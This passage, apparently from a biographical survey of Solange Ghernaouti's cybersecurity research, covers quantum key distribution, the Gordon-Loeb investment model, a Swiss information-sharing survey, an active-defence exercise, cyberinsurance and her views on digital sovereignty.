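To detect her, the hospital and the laboratory openly compare a sample of their bits and then discard the sample. The chance that she has left no error in *n* compared bits is (¾)ⁿ, which is about 0.3 per cent for 20 bits and less than one in a million for 50. Real equipment also causes some errors, so users discard the whole key only if the error rate exceeds a set limit. The method reveals a listener before the hospital has sent anything secret, although it does not stop anyone from listening.

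Quantum key distribution also leaves much unprotected. The two parties must verify each other's identity, or an impostor could exchange a separate key with each of them. Light fades in optical fibre, so a long route may need relay stations that the users have to trust. As Ghernaouti wrote in the ITU guide while SECOQC was under way, encrypting data in transit is pointless if the recipient then stores it insecurely.

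How the SECOQC partners divided the work is unconfirmed. A team in a business faculty is unlikely to have built the optical equipment. The group's other work suggests it was better suited to studying how to manage such a network and who would pay for it.

In May 2015, HEC Lausanne announced that Ghernaouti and her team were taking part in two new European projects, almost certainly E-Crime and PRISMACLOUD. E-Crime, which she had been involved in since 2014, was about the economic effects of cybercrime. Ghernaouti had already written in the treaty book that reliable statistics on cybercrime were hard to get, and that poor knowledge could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the security they needed. For instance, a bank may hide a theft to protect its reputation, and a firm selling protection gains from a high estimate of the losses.

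She probably had a smaller role in E-Crime than accounts that use the word "partner" suggest. The evidence for her role is a page on the project's website about its security committee. In European projects, such a committee usually checks whether results are too sensitive to publish. It is unconfirmed whether the Lausanne team also did research for E-Crime, so the project's findings on the cost of cybercrime should not be credited to the group.

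In 2015 the group joined the consortium of PRISMACLOUD, a project on privacy and security in the cloud. Simms's thesis had relied mainly on audits and assigned responsibilities, but cryptography can reduce how much the customer has to trust the provider. If a hospital encrypts its files before sending them and keeps the key, the provider can store them without being able to read them. Protecting the files is harder when the provider must also search them or pass part of one to an insurer, because ordinary software has to read data to work on it. The Lausanne team's share of PRISMACLOUD's results is unconfirmed.

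## 2016 to 2026: security spending, information sharing and control of digital systems

ISAAM could show an executive where protection was weak, but not how much to spend on it. Ghernaouti addressed that question at a conference in Paris in October 2016 with Marcus Matthias Keupp of the Military Academy at ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, and two doctoral researchers at Lausanne, Dimitri Percia David and Alain Mermoud. *Cyber Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* extended a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb had published in 2002.

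### The Gordon-Loeb model

In the original model, a firm that spends nothing on security faces a chance *v* of a breach, which would cost it *L* francs. Spending *z* lowers the chance to S(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses the *z* that maximises

(*v* − S(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

which is the loss it expects to avoid, minus the bill. Suppose that *v* is 0.5, *L* is 1,000,000 francs and S = *v*/(1 + *az*), where *a* stands for how much protection each franc buys and equals 0.00001. The firm should keep spending until the last franc saves exactly one franc of expected loss, which happens when *vaL*/(1 + *az*)² = 1. Here *vaL* is 5, so 1 + *az* is √5, and the best *z* is about 123,600 francs. The chance of a breach falls from 50 to about 22 per cent, and the firm is some 152,800 francs better off than with no security at all.

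Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S, the best level of spending never exceeds *vL*/*e*, about 37 per cent of the loss the firm would expect without that spending. In the example, the ceiling is about 183,900 francs. Mermoud (2019), in *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing*, gave a smaller example in which data are worth 1,000,000 francs, the chance of an attack is 15 per cent and an attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 120,000 francs and the ceiling is 44,400 francs.

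The ceiling is a maximum, not a recommended budget. The firm in the first example would waste money by spending up to it. If a breach could cost the firm only 200,000 francs, it should spend nothing, because even the first franc would save no more than a franc.

### When the ceiling fails

The ceiling depends on the assumption that protection improves smoothly, with each extra franc helping less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that real firms often have to buy security in large pieces. Percia David and colleagues therefore allowed the chance of a breach to drop in jumps, and let the firm plan over several periods instead of one.

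Both changes can affect how much a firm should spend. Suppose a breach would cost a firm 1 million francs, and the only useful protection is a system that costs 300,000 francs and cuts the chance of a breach from 50 to 10 per cent. Half a system protects nothing. The full system reduces the expected loss by 400,000 francs, so the firm gains 100,000 by buying it, although the price is far above the ceiling. If the system cost 500,000 francs, it would not be worth buying for one year, but over two years of the same risk it would reduce the expected loss by 800,000.

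The paper examined big data analytics, software that searches very large and fast-growing collections of data for signs of an attack. Once a firm has paid for the system, analysing more data costs almost nothing. Percia David and colleagues also argued that a defender who sees where an attack is happening can protect that spot instead of paying to guard every possible entrance. They concluded that the best level of spending would fall substantially.

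Whether better technology lowers the best level of spending depends on how good the firm's tools were before. If new technology makes each franc in the smooth example four times as effective, the best spending drops from 123,600 to about 86,800 francs. But a firm with much poorer tools, where *a* is only 0.000004, should spend about 103,600 francs, and more if *a* rises to 0.00001. The argument was also purely theoretical, and attackers can buy better software too.

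The basic model also includes only the firm's own losses. If a breach at the power company costs its customers another 3,000,000 francs, the best amount to spend for the company and its customers together is about 347,200 francs, but the company has no financial reason to spend more than 123,600. This gap is one reason economists are interested in cheaper ways to improve security, such as sharing information.

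### Why security managers share, or don't

If one bank recognises a new kind of malware and warns the others, they can block it without discovering it themselves. But each bank is tempted to use the others' warnings without sharing its own. In a simple version of the theory, which Mermoud cites, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares.

In the opening article of his thesis, written for the same Paris conference, he, Keupp, Ghernaouti and Percia David proposed that people share more when they expect something in return, useful information, a well-run exchange and a better reputation, and that trust strengthens each effect. They illustrated this with MELANI, the Swiss government's reporting and analysis centre for information assurance, but did not test it statistically.

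*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a later article that Ghernaouti did not co-author, tested this by surveying a closed group run by MELANI. The group's 424 members were senior security managers from critical infrastructure and the public sector. The government checked their backgrounds before admitting them, but at the time nothing obliged them to share information. All of them were sent an online questionnaire in October 2017, and 262 (62 per cent) replied. The main models use data from the 188 members who answered all the relevant questions.

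The questionnaire measured sharing in two ways. Frequency was how often members passed on their own knowledge, and it averaged 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. Intensity was how often they commented on someone else's warning, and it averaged 2.34 on a seven-step scale from "never" to "every time", between "rarely" and "occasionally". The five factors were attitude, reciprocity (split into two kinds), cost, reputation and trust.

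| Factor | What the member believes | Frequency | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Sharing reduces security risks | 0.19 | 0.36* |
| Social reciprocity | Others will help me in return | 0.22* | 0.40* |
| Transactional reciprocity | Sharing will bring me pay or job security | 0.24* | 0.19 |
| Executional cost | Sharing takes too much time and effort | −0.23* | −0.48* |
| Reputation | Sharing improves my standing in the group | −0.11 | 0.09 |
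| Trust | My colleagues' information is reliable and useful | 0.30* | −0.18 |

The numbers are coefficients from the full models, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. A member who rated the cost of sharing one point higher scored about 0.23 points lower on frequency, other things being equal. The intensity coefficients are on a different scale. A member with a 50 per cent chance of exceeding a given level of commenting would have about a 31 per cent chance if he rated the cost one point higher.

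The effort of sharing information is the most consistent obstacle, which is believable because the participants are busy. The 2016 article proposed that reputation would matter, but the survey found no significant association between reputation and either measure. Mermoud and colleagues suggested that their questions about reputation, which came from research on public online communities, were poorly suited to a confidential group. The survey is therefore evidence against the 2016 proposal about reputation, but it is not conclusive.

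Members described their own behaviour in a single survey. Managers who often share may trust their colleagues as a result of sharing, rather than share because they trust them. People who ignore MELANI's warnings may also have ignored its questionnaire, in which case the true level of sharing was even lower.

Mermoud and colleagues warned governments against making sharing compulsory, because people who are forced to share may send information that is late, irrelevant or false. An earlier version of the study, *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, also identified limits to mandatory breach reporting. But everyone in the sample had joined voluntarily, so the survey cannot show how a compulsory system would compare. The survey better supports the thesis's other advice, to make sharing quicker and easier.

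In 2019, Ghernaouti returned to information sharing in work with Cellier and Bastien Wanner that also dealt with medical records. A hospital under attack may want to warn other hospitals by sending them its computer logs, but the logs may reveal which patients' files the staff had opened. Removing those details takes time, and the time needed to share information had discouraged MELANI's members. The solution proposed in the 2019 papers is unconfirmed.

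### Co-authors and doctoral students

Ghernaouti published with several doctoral researchers but did not supervise all of their theses. SERVAL lists Keupp and Kévin Huguenin, another professor at HEC Lausanne, as the directors of Mermoud's thesis.

Huguenin alone directed the thesis by Percia David (2020), *Three Articles on the Economics of Information-Systems Defense Capability*. It examines how operators of critical infrastructure can acquire the equipment, people and knowledge they need to defend their systems. The article on equipment develops the spending model from the 2016 paper. The article on people estimates what recruits give up in income, leisure and benefits when they serve in the Swiss Armed Forces, which lack staff to run their information systems. The article on knowledge examines how far people share information because they expect to learn from it.

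Both men thanked Huguenin for "taking over" their supervision, so somebody else probably supervised them before. It may have been Ghernaouti, given the 2016 papers, but neither man names the earlier supervisor. Keupp funded both projects. The theses are therefore best treated as the work of Ghernaouti's co-authors. The two men still work together. HES-SO, the university of applied sciences for western Switzerland, lists Percia David on a project to map the country's cybersecurity sector in 2025 and 2026, with Mermoud as a partner.

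The evidence for Laura Crespo is better. CUSO, an association of universities in western Switzerland, names Ghernaouti as supervisor of her project on Switzerland's role in international security and its cybersecurity strategy. The project appears in a list of doctoral programme alumni, but this does not establish whether Crespo finished. The list includes people whose subject was "not yet defined", and her entry, like most, has no completion date.

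Wanner was completing a doctorate in information systems at Lausanne in 2020. His author profile that year listed no supervisor, but it listed a master's degree in law, crime and the security of information technology, which closely matches the Lausanne programme that Ghernaouti had directed.

### Striking back at an attacker

Shared warnings help others prepare, but they may not stop an attack already under way. Ghernaouti pointed out in 2011 that active defence could break the criminal law. Swiss law now allows two state bodies to use active defence under certain conditions. She and Wanner studied how this worked in a national exercise in November 2019 and published their case study in the Kosciuszko Institute's *European Cybersecurity Journal* (2020).

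In the scenario, an invented terrorist group attacked Zurich's main station while three of its members awaited trial. At the same time, cyberattacks hit banks, the railway, air traffic control and two energy suppliers, and a national power cut became possible. The Federal Intelligence Service traced the cyberattacks to a technical university abroad. Officials considered three responses:

| Response | Who had to approve it | Wanner and Ghernaouti's main objection |
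|---|---|---|
| The intelligence service enters the foreign system to gather information | The defence minister, after consulting two other ministers | It would not stop the attack |
| The intelligence service enters the system and disrupts it | The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government | Approval takes time, and the other state may retaliate |
| The army enters the system and disrupts it | The Federal Council | A military response carries a greater risk of escalation |

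Officials recommended disruption by the intelligence service. Most of the targets were civilian, and diplomacy had failed. Wanner and Ghernaouti agreed, but thought information gathering should start as soon as the government declares an emergency, because it has to come before any disruption. They also warned that a country should strike back only if its defences can withstand retaliation.

The exercise showed that parts of the government failed to share information with each other. For a while, officials did not know whether the national security group or the new cyber group should prepare the options. Military staff whose systems were under attack drafted a request for help, but others had already settled the options without telling them. Wanner and Ghernaouti wanted experts to be involved from the start and the federal cybersecurity delegate to have a permanent seat in the national security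 group.

This is useful evidence about procedure, but the two authors also wrote that the exercise had demonstrated the value of active defence. It could not, because the scenario supplied a verified source for the attack, which is the hardest part to establish. In a real crisis the university's computers might themselves be hijacked, and the attackers could move to other machines after losing them. Wanner was also not a detached observer, since he worked for the defence department, which includes both the intelligence service and the army.

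### Insurance against cyberattacks

A firm may insure itself against attacks it can't prevent. In the terms of the Gordon-Loeb model, insurance passes some of the loss from a breach to somebody else but leaves the chance of a breach unchanged. In SATW's *The Cyberinsurance Challenge for Cyberrisk Governance*, Ghernaouti objected that most organisations used insurance to make up for weaknesses in their own protection, and so dealt only with the symptoms of poor security, not its causes.

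She cited NotPetya, malware that in 2017 cost the industrial group Saint-Gobain 250 million euros and the shipping company Maersk between 200 and 300 million dollars. Malware that hits many companies at once is a problem for insurers. An insurer might cover 100 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing 10 million francs. If the losses are unrelated, it can expect about one claim a year. But if a single worm strikes all the firms together, it may pay nothing for decades and then a billion francs in one year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer may not survive the bad year. Percia David took a firmer view in his thesis, writing that no private or public insurer would cover cascading failures of critical infrastructure.

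Insurance can also address causes, because an insurer may refuse a firm that has no working backups or charge it more. Ghernaouti saw that insurers would need to assess their clients' security maturity and perhaps certify their procedures. This would create a commercial use for methods like ISAAM, provided that a good grade predicts smaller losses. Her criticism therefore applies best to firms that buy insurance instead of protecting their systems.

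### Dependence, surveillance and artificial intelligence

By the time she left the university, Ghernaouti was asking who controls the systems everyone depends on. In remarks that UNIL published in November 2024, she said that people were losing control of their data, handing decisions to artificial intelligence they could not control, and becoming dependent on dominant foreign companies, which could then shape the present and the future. She also said "the invisible hand of algorithms has replaced that of the market", and criticised the belief that technology can solve every problem.

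She offered these opinions without measurements, but parts of them could be tested. If a bank lets a program refuse loans, an auditor can check whether any employee can explain or reverse a refusal. A government can list the services that would stop if one foreign supplier withdrew. Her statement that the digital economy is an economy of surveillance is fairly easy to support, since many companies earn money from personal data. Her claim that artificial intelligence has the power to coerce people is harder to show, because it requires evidence that the technology changes what people do against their will.

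Ghernaouti's honorary lecture that December also dealt with artificial intelligence and was to be followed by a discussion with the journalist Myret Zaki. What she argued there is unconfirmed, as are any statements she made on these subjects in 2025 and 2026.

Her concern about dependence is no longer unusual in Switzerland. *Cybersecurity Threat Radar 2026* (2026), published by Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, has one chapter on digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own digital systems, and another on how artificial intelligence multiplies risk. Swisscom has a commercial interest in digital sovereignty because it sells Swiss customers an alternative to foreign cloud services.

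The best reply to Ghernaouti is that independence can make people less safe. A small clinic that takes its records back from a large foreign provider may have only one part-time technician to protect them, while the provider can pay specialists to watch its systems day and night. A Swiss supplier could also go bankrupt, raise its prices or suffer a breach, and it would probably still use foreign chips and software. On this view, customers need to be able to leave a supplier, wherever it is based.

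The reply is strong when the danger is theft or neglect, but weaker when the danger is the provider itself or a government that can give the provider orders, because skilled staff can't protect a clinic from their own employer's decisions. Being able to leave helps in both cases, but only if the clinic keeps a recent copy of its records that another system can read, and has tested the move before it needs to make it.
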